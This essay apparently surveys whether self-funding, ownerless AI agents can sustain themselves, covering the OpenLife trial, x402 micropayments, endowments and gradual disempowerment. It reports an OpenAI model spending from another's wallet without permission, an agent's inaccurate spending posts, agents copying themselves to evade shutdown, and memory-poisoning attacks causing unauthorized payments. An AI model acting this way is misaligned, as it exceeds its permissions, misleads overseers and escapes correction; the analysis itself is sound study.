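Qu and colleagues' definition has four parts. The agent works without a person supervising it in real time, and it gets and spends enough money to keep going without a fixed sponsor. It can carry on elsewhere if one host shuts it down, and it can change its methods when conditions change. Since an agent may manage some of these and not others, they describe four levels:

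| Level | What the agent can do | Who can easily stop it |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Carry out long tasks on a sponsor's money | The sponsor |
| 2 | Cover its own costs | The company that hosts it |
| 3 | Also move or copy itself to other hosts | No single company |
| 4 | Also revise its own strategy and code | No single company, even if the rules change |

An agent reaches the second level when it breaks even:

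expected revenue ≥ model use + tools + hosting + transaction fees + retries

Model use is the charge for running the language model. Retries are the model and tool calls the agent wastes when it fails and has to start again. The condition leaves out returns on savings, so an agent with a large enough endowment could fail it and still survive.

Retries can matter a great deal. Suppose an agent translates leaflets for $5 each. An attempt costs $2 in model use, and hosting and tools cost $60 a month. If every attempt succeeds, the agent needs 20 customers a month:

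$60 ÷ ($5 − $2) = 20

If half of its attempts fail, it makes two attempts per leaflet on average, which cost $4, and it needs 60 customers:

$60 ÷ ($5 − $4) = 60

An agent that covers its own running costs can still make money for somebody. Qu and colleagues consider what happens to the earnings if an agent copies itself. Each copy could keep its own money, they could all share a wallet with the developer, or each could send the developer part of its surplus as a tax. Qu and colleagues expect the versions that pay the developer to appear first, because developers have a reason to build them. With a shared wallet, the developer could also empty it and leave the copies without money.

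### Tokens and credits

In Spore.fun, an experiment that began in late 2024, each agent has to pay for itself, and its survival depends on a token it issues. An agent that profits can "breed", which starts a new agent. This selects for agents that are good at attracting token buyers, who may not want any service from the agent. As with ai16z, the buyers' money is outside capital. Qu and colleagues observe that most agents with their own wallets rely on a single source of money, typically memecoins, so one change in a platform's policy could cut them off.

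Conway's Automaton, from February 2026, is closer to the original idea of StorJ. The agent buys computing with what it earns in its own wallet, and shuts down when its credits run out. But it depends on one company's closed hosting service, and the company could refuse to serve it however much money it has. This puts it at the second level at best.

### Six agents with $600 each

*OpenLife* (Masumori, Doi and colleagues, 2026) describes the most thorough test of this idea, a Japanese research project in which six agents each started with $600 and no assigned task. The cost of every language model call came out of the agent's budget, and an agent would stop if its budget ran out. Two of the agents ran on Claude Sonnet 4.6, two on Gemini 3.1 Pro, one on GPT-5.4 and one on a small model on a local machine.

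At first the software woke Sami, the first of the six, every five minutes, day and night. The model has no memory of its own, so each time it had to read its diary for a record of what it had done. Each wake-up cost a few cents, and most of the daily budget went on waking up and going back to sleep until the researchers lengthened the interval.

None of the six agents earned enough to keep running on its $600. From 9 May 2026, the researchers gave them an allowance of $15 a day.

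The researchers had kept all the agents running, and Sami needed the allowance as much as the others did. Enterprise DNA's *The abandoned agent that's still alive and self-employed, five months later*, which relied on a thread on X, wrongly reported that five agents had shut down and that Sami had survived by freelancing.

Sami's own posts have added to the confusion. On day 79, samiopenlife's *79 Days, $2,370 Spent, $50 Earned* put its spending at about four times the original $600. That total is just $30 a day multiplied by 79 days. Three weeks earlier, samiopenlife's *What $15 a Day Buys You* had multiplied 58 days by $15 to get $870. Neither post measured what Sami had actually spent. Sami started on 27 March, so by day 79 it had received the allowance for 36 days. Unless the researchers topped up its budget before 9 May, it can't have spent much more than this:

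$600 + (36 × $15) = $1,140

The agent's statements about itself are generally weak evidence. The day-79 post, for example, also advertises a booklet of Sami's essays as "A year of trying to figure out what I am." Still, the $50 covered only 2% to 6% of the costs, whichever of the three totals is used.

Sami earned the $50 by building a bot for an early client. Masumori and colleagues count a $5 sale on day 85, when a stranger bought a book of Sami's essays, as its first independent income, which suggests that they had assigned or arranged the bot job. Sami costs $15 a day to run, so it would have to sell three books a day to support itself that way.

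### What Sami tried

Sami's posts describe a series of failures. *I'm an AI Agent With a $600 Budget* (sami openlife, 2026) covers the first four days, and the day-79 log covers most of the rest.

| Attempt | What happened | Likely obstacle |
|---|---|---|
| Four programming bounties worth $375 in total | The web page offering them disappeared | An unreliable client |
| Bids for jobs on NEAR Agent Market | The marketplace's clients rejected all of them | Few customers, or weak bids |
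| A listing on ClawGig, a marketplace for agents | No jobs came | No customers |
| About 30 days of articles on dev.to, then a move to Zenn | Both sites shut its account without giving a reason | Identity, or poor articles |
| Articles on Qiita | The site limited how often it could post | Account rules |

The bans may have been discrimination against a non-human writer or a response to spam, for which websites also ban people. Masumori and colleagues report that the agents' mass posting drew little response and that somebody dismissed it as "slop".

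The researchers blame both the agents and their surroundings. They found that a model could competently solve a problem somebody gave it but was much weaker at finding problems worth solving for its own survival. The agents ran on $15 a day, but Uro composed more than a thousand pieces of music, and Sami built a game largely because a stranger on a forum had asked for one. Liv ran a command using a password-like key from an unsolicited email before checking who had sent it.

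Lack of initiative only partly explains the agents' failure to cover their running costs. Their software came with an instruction not to pursue self-preservation or acquire resources, and the software also kept them quiet unless somebody addressed them. In late April the researchers removed both restrictions and told the agents that they were artificial life. The agents then started many more activities unprompted, but they still didn't earn enough.

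People helped the six agents by creating accounts for them, repairing faults and building features the agents requested. A truly abandoned agent would have had no such help, so it would probably have done worse with the same models. Newer models might do better, since the six agents used models from early 2026.

### Other small incomes

AI Tinkerers' *Anicca* (2026), a listing for a talk in May, describes another agent in Tokyo, a "self-funding Buddhist AI" that sells apps, e-books, music and food. Anicca runs on Claude and gives 10% of its revenue to ten people as a basic income. Its recurring revenue was $67.99 a month, so each person would get about 68 cents a month. "Self-funding" is the project's own description, and the full $67.99 would pay for four and a half days at Sami's rate. Anicca may cost less to run than Sami, though it carries out more than 60 scheduled jobs.

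Qu and colleagues cite an agent that published more than 2,000 blog posts and earned about $200 in a week, or about $29 a day. That would be enough for Sami, but the figure comes from the developer's LinkedIn post and covers only one week. The agent earned about 10 cents per post, so it depended on a platform that would allow thousands of posts.

In 2025, agents in an experiment called the AI Village raised about $2,000 for charity. According to *Season recap of the village*, running them cost about $3,700 a month, not counting the developers' work. The organizers said they wanted to test how well agents could do the task, not to show that this was an efficient way to raise money. When a reader asked how much of the money came from donors who found the bots funny, they said it was hard to tell. The same question applies to Sami's book, which is about life as an AI. Novelty can support a few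 agents, but it wears off as more appear.

### A market of five-cent payments

Agents can also sell to other software. The most widely used system for this is x402, named after "402 Payment Required", a web status code that went almost unused for decades. A program requests data from a website, such as a stock quote, and the site replies with the price. The program then signs a payment, usually in the dollar stablecoin USDC, and sends it with a second request. A company called a facilitator checks the signature, submits the payment to the blockchain and covers the network fee. The protocol doesn't require buyers or sellers to identify themselves.

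Jin, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *The Web4 Agent Economy*, counted 11,641,544 of these payments on Base, a blockchain built by the exchange Coinbase, in the 30 days to early August 2026. The payments averaged 5.5 cents and came to $639,049, spread over 84,314 sellers:

$639,049 ÷ 84,314 = $7.58 per seller

Bitquery's *The x402 protocol moved $2.6 billion last month* (2026), a count by a company that sells blockchain data, found that the median seller on Base took in $2.50 in August. The average seller's income that month was higher, enough to keep Sami running for half a day. Fewer than 6% of July's sellers sold anything in August, but among the roughly 1,300 that had taken at least ten payments in July, about three quarters were still selling a month later.

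Jin and colleagues counted only USDC payments made on one blockchain through facilitators they could identify, which left out other stablecoins, other networks and rival systems. One rival system, from the payment companies Stripe and Tempo, handled about $25,000 in its first few weeks, according to Visa's *Agentic payments from the ground up* (2026). Agents can also take ordinary bank payments through a person or a company, which no blockchain count would include.

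A broader count can also be misleading. The $2.6 billion in Bitquery's title covers every payment of the same technical form on five blockchains, and 88% of it went through a single contract that people use to move USDC between blockchains. On Base, one wallet paid one other address 13.2 million times in 52 days, about three times a second, so all those payments came from only one customer.

### Real customers

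Some of the apparent trade on Base isn't real trade. In *How Agentic Is Agentic Commerce?*, Ling, Zhou and colleagues (2026) traced 136.7 million x402 payments from September 2025 to June 2026. In 21% of them, a wallet paid itself or the money moved in a closed loop. Another 64% stayed within groups of linked wallets, such as wallets that shared an unusual source of funds. Some of those could be a company's legitimate internal transfers, but they aren't sales to outsiders.

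Faking activity costs the faker almost nothing because facilitators pay the fees. Ling and colleagues calculate that anyone could reproduce the whole 136.7 million for about $356,000 in fees, which the facilitators would cover. A project has a reason to pay itself if it wants to look popular or collect rewards tied to activity.

The payments were worth $44.1 million in total. Of this, $187,861 demonstrably reached a service that Ling and colleagues could name, and at most $20.3 million could have gone to independent sellers. If all of that money had gone to agents costing $15 a day, it would have supported between 45 and about 4,800 of them over the 280 days:

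$187,861 ÷ 280 ÷ $15 ≈ 45

$20.3 million ÷ 280 ÷ $15 ≈ 4,800

The true figure is somewhere in this very wide range, but Coinbase's catalogue of x402 services gives little reason for optimism. The 25,163 listings on Base shared only 811 payment addresses. Of these, 624 had ever received a payment, and their median lifetime revenue was $3.96.

A payment record doesn't show whether an AI agent or an ordinary script made the payment. In *Who's Actually Paying?*, an analysis for the blockchain intelligence company TRM Labs, Hodge (2026) removed suspicious payments on three blockchains, which left $25.6 million in payments since May 2025. Hodge then looked for buyers that made small payments of varying sizes, assuming that an agent shops around while a script keeps buying the same thing. Between 0.6% and 7.5% of the money appeared to come from agents, depending on how strict the test was. These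 apparent agents spent roughly $5,000 to $11,000 a month in 2026. Hodge acknowledges that the method would miss an agent that keeps paying for one service.

Whether the buyers are AIs matters for claims about an "agent economy", but a seller can also pay its bills with money from scripts. The more important finding for an agent like Sami is that little money reaches independent sellers of any kind.

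Transaction fees on Base come to about a fifth of a typical small payment, by Bitquery's estimate. If facilitators stopped covering these fees, agents selling answers for a cent would have to raise their prices or earn less.

An agent can also lose income because of faulty software. Jin and colleagues collected problem reports from developers and found nine about payments. One program recorded finished work as complete even though the payment had failed, and another system rejected a payment that the buyer had authorized. The records include a substantive response from the developers in only one of the nine cases.

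### Whether agents can do paid work

The best evidence that agents are becoming able to earn enough to cover their running costs comes from tests on freelance work. The Center for AI Safety and the company Scale AI built one of these tests from real commissions. Epoch AI's *Remote Labor Index* describes the test's 240 projects, in fields such as architecture, video animation and data analysis. They represent more than 6,000 hours of work, worth over $140,000. An agent passes a project if its work is as good as a client would expect from a professional.

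In April 2026, Qu and colleagues cited a top score of 2.5% as a reason to doubt that agents could support themselves. That score is now out of date. The Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* reports that GPT-5.5 completed 6.3% of the projects, Claude Opus 4.8 completed 8.3% and Claude Fable 5 completed 15.8%. Anthropic has since released a newer version of Fable.

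A rate of 15.8% sounds too low to live on, but freelance projects pay far more than five cents. The average one in the test was worth about $583. If an agent could get hired for every attempt, and clients paid only for acceptable work, it would earn about $92 per attempt:

$583 × 15.8% ≈ $92

That would cover Sami's allowance for six days. The estimate is generous, because the projects an agent can finish are probably cheaper than average, and Fable 5 may cost more to run than Sami's model. More seriously, five out of six clients would get bad work and wouldn't hire the agent again. An agent that could tell which jobs it would fail and turn them down would be in a much stronger position, even with the same overall ability.

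Agents score higher when the task is easier to check. Snorkel AI's *Agents' Last Exam v1.1* covers 122 long professional tasks with verifiable results. Gemini 4 Carbon passed 45.9% of them, Claude Opus 5.5 passed 43.4% and GPT-6 Astra passed 42.6%.

Both tests begin after the hardest part of Sami's job, because somebody has already found the work, described it and supplied the files. Brand and Burnham (2026), in *What do “economic value” benchmarks tell us?*, make a similar point about the Remote Labor Index and two other tests. They expect progress on these tests to come with real usefulness, but think the tasks are too self-contained for a high score to mean that AI could take over a whole profession. A freelancer also has to win clients, find out what they want and get them to pay.

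An agent with its own budget also has to spend well. *Agent Money Benchmark* (Chen, Hsieh and Fu, 2026), a test by the payments company BlockRun, gave 12 models money to buy information for a client in 80 payment tasks with simulated sellers and 76 research questions with live data. Three models completed 79 of the 80 payment tasks without a payment or budget error, but nine fell for a seller's trap at least once, usually by paying twice or paying more than the list price. Counting money spent on failed tasks and poor answers, Claude Fable 5.2 wasted an estimated $21.00 of every $100, and GPT-6 Luna wasted $70.80. At those rates, an agent spending $15 a day would spend $11.85 of it usefully if it ran on Fable and $4.38 if it ran on Luna.

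### Ability, customers and accounts

Masumori and colleagues argue that today's internet excludes agents that act for themselves. Sign-up forms ask for a phone number or proof that the user is human, which an agent can't provide without help. *AI Agents Can Already Pay in Crypto* (Daodu, 2026) reported in October that Amazon and JPMorgan were blocking even agents that could already pay.

Identity checks limit an agent's earning more than its spending. Qu and colleagues list services that sell access to language models or rent out computers for crypto, so an agent can buy most of what it needs without a bank account. Selling to people is harder, because the customers are on marketplaces and publishing sites that check who holds each account.

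But x402 has no such checks, and its sellers still make very little. This suggests that identity is not the only obstacle, or even the main one. A customer who wants something a language model can do can usually rent the same model directly. Sami would have to offer something more, such as a reputation, a useful collection of data or a better way of doing the job. It started with none of these, as new businesses run by people often do.

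Lack of ability probably explains more of Sami's failure than it would explain of the failure of an agent launched today. The six agents wasted money on wake-ups, wrote articles that few people wanted and missed chances to do paid work. Stronger models should make fewer of these mistakes. But they would help less if a marketplace has no jobs to offer, and they would make it easier for customers to do the work without hiring an agent.

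An agent could make money through crime without having to satisfy customers. Qu and colleagues warn that an agent rewarded for revenue might discover that spam or phishing pays better than honest work, even if its developer never intended that. They argue that training it to respect the law should reduce the risk but not remove it. Masumori and colleagues saw no attempts at harmful escalation or escape among their agents, even though they had removed the instruction against self-preservation. However, people were monitoring the agents and could halt any of them, so the trial provides little evidence of how an unmonitored agent would behave.

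A person can solve the identity problem by opening accounts for an agent, as the OpenLife researchers did. But marketplaces and payment companies deal with the account holder. Anicca, for example, sends out its basic income through Stripe, which has to know who holds the account. Whoever opens such an account can usually redirect the agent's earnings or close the account, whatever the developers have arranged for the key to the agent's crypto wallet.

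## Whether ownerless AI capital could sustain itself and grow

Sami had to look for customers because $600 earns almost no interest. An agent with a large enough endowment could cover its costs from investment income and would not need customers. If the income exceeded those costs, the agent could reinvest the difference indefinitely, because it would have no owner to claim dividends.

### Living on investment income

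Suppose an agent costs $30 a day to run, twice Sami's allowance. Qu and colleagues cite a cost of about $1 an hour for an agent that uses MiniMax M2.5, a cheap Chinese model, so $30 would cover that and a small server. Over a year it comes to $10,950. An agent that staked ether at 3% would need this much capital:

$10,950 ÷ 3% = $365,000

At 2.74%, the staking rate in May 2026, an agent would need about $400,000 in staked ether to support itself. It would also have to run a staking computer or use a service like Lido, which keeps a tenth of the yield and so raises the requirement to about $444,000. Many individuals could afford to give that much away. At November's price, the unclaimed ether that the 2016 DAO's curators have staked would support about 290 such agents.

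The requirement will probably fall, because AI is getting cheaper very quickly. Roodman and Bye (2026), in *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology*, estimate that the cost of reaching a given benchmark score has fallen 13-fold a year. In January 2025, OpenAI's o3 could score 75% on a test of PhD-level science for about 30 cents a question. Less than 18 months later, a newer OpenAI model did as well for $0.0004. The full study, Roodman's *The plunging price of thought* (2026), puts the average fall at about 47% a quarter, which leaves 53% of the price each time:

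1 ÷ 0.53^4 ≈ 13

Prices fall fastest when a level of ability is new. Roodman and Bye found that they fall about 75-fold a year at first and 4.7-fold a year two years later. An agent that stays at the same level of ability would therefore save less each year. The table shows what it would need after one year at the average rate and at the slower one.

| Fall in costs | Yearly cost | Capital needed at 3% | Capital needed at 2.74% |
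|---|---|---|---|
| None | $10,950 | $365,000 | $400,000 |
| 4.7-fold | $2,330 | $78,000 | $85,000 |
| 13-fold | $842 | $28,000 | $31,000 |

These figures hold only if every cost falls as fast as the price of the model. If $3 of the $30 pays for a server and transaction fees that don't get cheaper, a 13-fold fall in the other $27 brings the daily cost to $5.08. The agent then needs $68,000 at 2.74%, more than twice the figure in the table. It needs $40,000 just to cover the server and fees, however cheap the model becomes.

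The savings also depend on the agent continuing to use a model of the same ability. An agent that lives on its yield can do that for decades if somebody still hosts a suitable model, but one that competes for customers will need better models, because its rivals will use them and customers will pay less for work that has become cheap to produce.

### Why software might accumulate

The idea that such a fund could become important dates from about 2016. In *Ascended Economy?*, published on Slate Star Codex 18 days before the theft from The DAO, the blogger Scott Alexander imagined a programmer combining a successful machine investor with a DAO-style fund. People would send it money and later get more back, with nobody involved in between. Such funds might beat Wall Street because no manager would take a cut. If software also ran the companies and did the work, the result could be robot companies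 "owned by robot capitalists".

Unlike Alexander's fund, an ownerless fund has no investors to pay, and software doesn't need food, housing or a pension, so the fund could reinvest everything left after its running costs. The money also wouldn't pass to heirs who might spend it. With nothing spent, capital growing at 3% a year doubles in about 23 years. At 2.74%, it doubles in nearly 26 years, and $1 million grows to more than $220 million in two centuries.

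Running costs slow the growth at first. If the $1 million supports the $30-a-day agent, $10,950 of the first year's $27,400 covers its costs, and the first doubling takes about 36 years. Later doublings are faster because the costs stay the same while the capital grows.

But software won't necessarily save. Uro's music-making in the OpenLife trial was closer to consumption than to investment. Xu (2026) argues in *The Agent Economy* for agents that own assets, pay for their own computing and deal with people as economic equals, but also notes that machines have no drive of their own to survive or prosper, so somebody has to give them that goal.

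Allen and colleagues describe why agents might save without being told to. Money and continued existence help with almost any goal, so an agent may pursue both as a means to its task, a tendency researchers call instrumental convergence. *A rogue OpenAI agent robbed a crypto wallet to obtain funds* (Grigera Naón, 2026) reports that in June 2026 an OpenAI research model needed nearly worthless test tokens to finish a programming task, so it checked 362 wallet addresses and spent from one without permission.

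### Growing faster than everyone else

A fund can grow and still shrink relative to the economy. If the economy grows by 3% a year after inflation, it grows 19-fold over a century. If the price of ether keeps pace with other prices, a fund that reinvests a 2.74% staking yield and spends nothing grows 15-fold over the same period, so its capital shrinks by 22% relative to the economy. Much of the staking yield is also newly created ether, which reduces each existing coin's share of the total supply.

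To gain share, an ownerless fund needs a return about as good as other investors get. Suppose ownerless and owned capital both earn 7%, but owners spend three percentage points of that and reinvest the rest:

Owned capital after 50 years: 1.04^50 ≈ 7 times the original

Ownerless capital after 50 years: 1.07^50 ≈ 29 times the original

Even with this advantage, ownerless capital that starts small takes a long time to catch up with owned capital. If it starts at $1 for every $1,000 of owned capital, it takes about 240 years.

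A 7% return would also be hard to get. Shares in ordinary companies might return that much, but a broker has to know who the account holder is. In crypto, a yield well above the staking rate usually means lending to riskier borrowers. And owners don't have to spend three points, since a company that pays no dividend can reinvest everything too, as many fast-growing companies do.

Companies can also raise money by selling shares, but an ownerless fund that did so would acquire owners. According to Epoch AI's *Our latest work*, the AI developer Anthropic spent $433 million on computing and infrastructure in 2023 and nearly $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026 alone. Its annualized spending rose about 92-fold in three years. A fund growing 2.74% a year would take about 167 years to grow that much.

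The major DAOs' treasuries total a little over $8 billion, less than Anthropic's computing bill for those three months. Epoch AI's *The finances of AI* puts the cost of a typical one-gigawatt AI data center at $38 billion up front and $0.9 billion a year to run. The treasuries would cover about a fifth of the up-front cost on paper, but much less in practice, since about four fifths of the value of large treasuries is in the DAOs' own tokens.

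Better AI doesn't close this gap by itself. A company can rent any model that an ownerless agent can, so an improvement in AI investing would help both. To catch up, the ownerless agent would have to use the same tools better, with less money and without a bank account.

### Frozen dollars and falling ether

An endowment in dollar stablecoins would avoid swings in the price of ether, but most stablecoins are issued by a company. Allen and colleagues note that Circle (USDC) and Tether (USDT) can freeze tokens and do so when sanctions authorities ask. The agent would still have its private key, but the stablecoin's contract would block any transfer of the frozen tokens. Payments through systems like x402 usually use these two companies' stablecoins, so an agent can't easily avoid them altogether.

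The agent could limit the damage by keeping its savings in ether and exchanging only a week's spending money at a time. Allen and colleagues mention Sky's DAI as a decentralized alternative, but an agent using DAI would depend on Sky's voters, who decide which loans and investments back it.

Ether has no issuer to freeze it, but its price can fall sharply. An agent that staked $400,000 of ether in late January 2026 would have held about $240,000 worth by late November. At a 2.74% yield, that stake would earn about $6,600 a year, enough to run the $30-a-day agent for 219 days. The agent could sell some ether each year to cover the remaining days, and if the price then stayed the same, its ether would last about 34 years.

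So an endowed agent can survive a bad year, especially if its costs are falling. But unless it can cut its spending, a fund that could have lasted forever will eventually run out. An agent that ran on three days out of five would need only $18 a day on average, about what the reduced yield could pay.

### Hosts and copies

A hosting company can shut an agent down no matter how much ether it has, and a model company can refuse its requests. Qu and colleagues accept that such companies could make these agents rarer but don't think they could prevent them, because an agent could spread itself over several providers and countries. Some networks also let people rent out their own processors. Allen and colleagues think small jobs such as running a model are likely to be cheaper there than at a large cloud company, though they say the evidence is thin. An agent renting from strangers would need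 a secure enclave to keep them from reading its key.

Qu and colleagues count an agent as able to persist if it starts new copies faster than hosts shut them down. This is expensive for an agent on a fixed income, which needs $800,000 of capital to keep two copies running at $30 a day each. Dormant backups cost very little, but at least one copy has to be running somewhere to detect a shutdown and start another. If every copy has the same private key, each extra machine is also another place it could be stolen from.

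Allen and colleagues cite two studies of whether agents can copy themselves this way. In the first, models made live copies of themselves on the same machine. In the second, models managed many of the steps needed to move to an outside host but not the whole process, and they had particular trouble with identity checks. The second study tested models that are now more than a year old, so it is weak evidence of what current models can do, though better models won't necessarily pass identity checks.

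### Theft

Software doesn't age, but it can lose everything in an afternoon. Suppose an agent has a 3% chance each year of losing all its capital to a thief. Its chance of keeping the money for 26 years, long enough to double it at 2.74%, is less than half:

0.97^26 ≈ 45%

Such funds would shrink on average, because thefts would take slightly more each year than the yield added. A human investor faces some of the same risk but can often insure against it, sue, or ask a bank to reverse a payment.

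AI makes theft easier. *OpenAI Just Showed That AI Can Drain a Crypto Wallet… on Purpose* (Harvey, 2026) reported that OpenAI's coding model GPT-5.3-Codex could empty vulnerable smart contracts. Allen and colleagues describe another system whose attacks would have taken more than $4.6 million from the contracts in a test set. They also found conflicting evidence on whether AI helps attackers or defenders more. Models were better at repairing flaws than at exploiting them in one benchmark, but worse in another.

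Defenders can repair a contract only if somebody has the power to change it. An immutable contract would therefore remain vulnerable to improved attacks unless its developers had fixed every serious flaw before releasing it.

A thief can also attack the agent instead of the contract. In experiments that Allen and colleagues describe, agents built with Eliza, the software behind ai16z, made unauthorized payments after small changes to their stored memory. Whoever runs an enclave may also be able to reset it to an earlier point and erase what the agent has learned since. An agent that had caught someone trying to cheat it could then face the same attempt again without remembering the first.

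Ana, the programmer in the earlier examples, could reduce this risk by separating the capital from the agent. She could put $400,000 of ether into an immutable contract that stakes it and releases at most $30 a day to the agent's wallet. Someone who fooled the agent would then get only the money in that wallet. But the contract couldn't move the ether to a better staking service or raise the allowance if hosting became more expensive. If the agent lost the key to its wallet, the contract would keep paying money that nobody could spend.

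### How near such agents are

Qu and colleagues argue that self-sovereign agents are near, pointing to components that already exist, such as crypto wallets and software that can test and install its own updates. They also say that reliability over long tasks remains a problem and that there is little evidence of agents supporting themselves for long in realistic conditions.

They answer the objection about cost by arguing that an agent doesn't need to be profitable at everything or all the time. One narrow line of work could be enough, and an agent with savings could wait for the next profitable period. The endowment figure strengthens their case, because one rich enthusiast could give an agent $400,000 and remove its need to earn anything. Enthusiasts have already given AI agents more than that.

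Qu and colleagues are less convincing on why businesses would build such agents. They argue that a developer would make more money from an agent that no platform can shut down, and offer Truth Terminal as a partial example, but Ayrey has Truth Terminal's key. A developer who wants the profit has good reason to keep a way to collect it, and an agent that pays its developer has a beneficiary, even if the developer can't withdraw the agent's savings. Qu and colleagues also suggest that some people will release agents as experiments, as Nakamoto did with Bitcoin. That explanation fits fully ownerless agents better.

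Allen and colleagues deny that a wallet alone makes an agent autonomous, but they share the concern about where the technology could lead. They warn that somebody might release "unstoppable autonomous agents" on purpose, or that such agents might escape from a company's control. These positions are consistent because an unstoppable agent needs more than money to pay for a server. It also needs somewhere to run that nobody can shut down, which current agents mostly lack.

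One proposal is to build limits into the contracts an agent uses. A spending cap would restrict how much the agent could spend in a day, and a circuit breaker would suspend it after a sudden jump in spending. Reputation systems are less useful, because an agent gets a bad reputation only after it has done harm. Caps and breakers would suit a careful developer, but somebody who wanted to release an unstoppable agent would leave them out.

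Authorities would also have trouble working out whom to regulate. US financial rules mostly apply where people exchange crypto for ordinary money, and an agent that received crypto and spent it directly on servers might never make that exchange. Allen and colleagues ask who would count as the operator of a service that such an agent had funded and launched by itself.

Qu and colleagues think even a few of these agents could matter, as early computer viruses did. The agents could also become employers, since a website called RentaHuman already lets agents hire people for physical tasks. Qu and colleagues worry about agents acting as "capital owners" who profit from human labour to fund their own growth. At $30 a day, the endowed agent couldn't hire anyone for long. To hire people at scale, an agent would need far more capital than it needs to survive, or customers who paid more than the workers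 cost.

### An economy that stops needing people

Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) worry about AI-run capital on a far larger scale, whoever owns it. *Gradual Disempowerment* argues that economies serve people reasonably well today because they depend on people. About 60% of US GDP pays for labour, and consumer spending makes up about 70% of GDP. People can buy coffee because others grow and ship it, and because they are paid for their own work.

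If AI can do nearly all the work of human employees and managers more cheaply, companies that keep them will tend to lose to companies that don't. Wages would disappear, and without them people would lose their influence as customers unless governments redistributed a great deal of money. Firms and workers might also stop investing in human skills they expect AI to replace, which would speed up the change.

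In the milder of two outcomes that Kulveit and colleagues describe, people stay well off through shares or government payments, but AI systems make more and more of the decisions. Almost all economic activity might eventually serve AI operations, such as building enormous amounts of computing infrastructure. In the more severe outcome, AI systems outbid people for land, energy and raw materials until many can't afford necessities. *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026), a critique of such scenarios, points out that they assume uninterrupted progress in AI.

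Kulveit and colleagues' argument hardly depends on ownerless capital. They mention it in one sentence, where they say that some AI systems may "effectively own themselves" and cite Alexander's Slate Star Codex essay. That essay also describes a battery company with ordinary shareholders that replaces its inventor with an algorithm, its workers with robots and its chief executive with software, because each change raises profits. Such a company could reinvest everything it earns and buy mainly from other automated companies while still having owners.

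Those owners would have powers that nobody has over an immutable contract. They could demand a dividend, sell their shares or close the company. The voters of Sky and Uniswap have shown that owners can be eager for a payout. A government could also tax the profits and give the money to people who no longer earned wages. Ownership doesn't guarantee any of this, since a company that paid out a lot would grow more slowly than a rival that paid out nothing, and people without shares would have no vote on the matter. But the owners or the state could still change what the company does.

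Ownerless capital would remove some of those options, which at a large enough scale would make gradual disempowerment harder to reverse. Ownerless capital is nowhere near that scale. For the foreseeable future, most AI-run capital will belong to companies with shareholders, so decisions about how to tax those companies and who can own them will affect many more people than rules for ownerless agents. Kulveit and colleagues see a danger in relying on taxes too, because a government funded mainly by taxes on AI companies' profits would need its citizens less and so have less reason to represent them.
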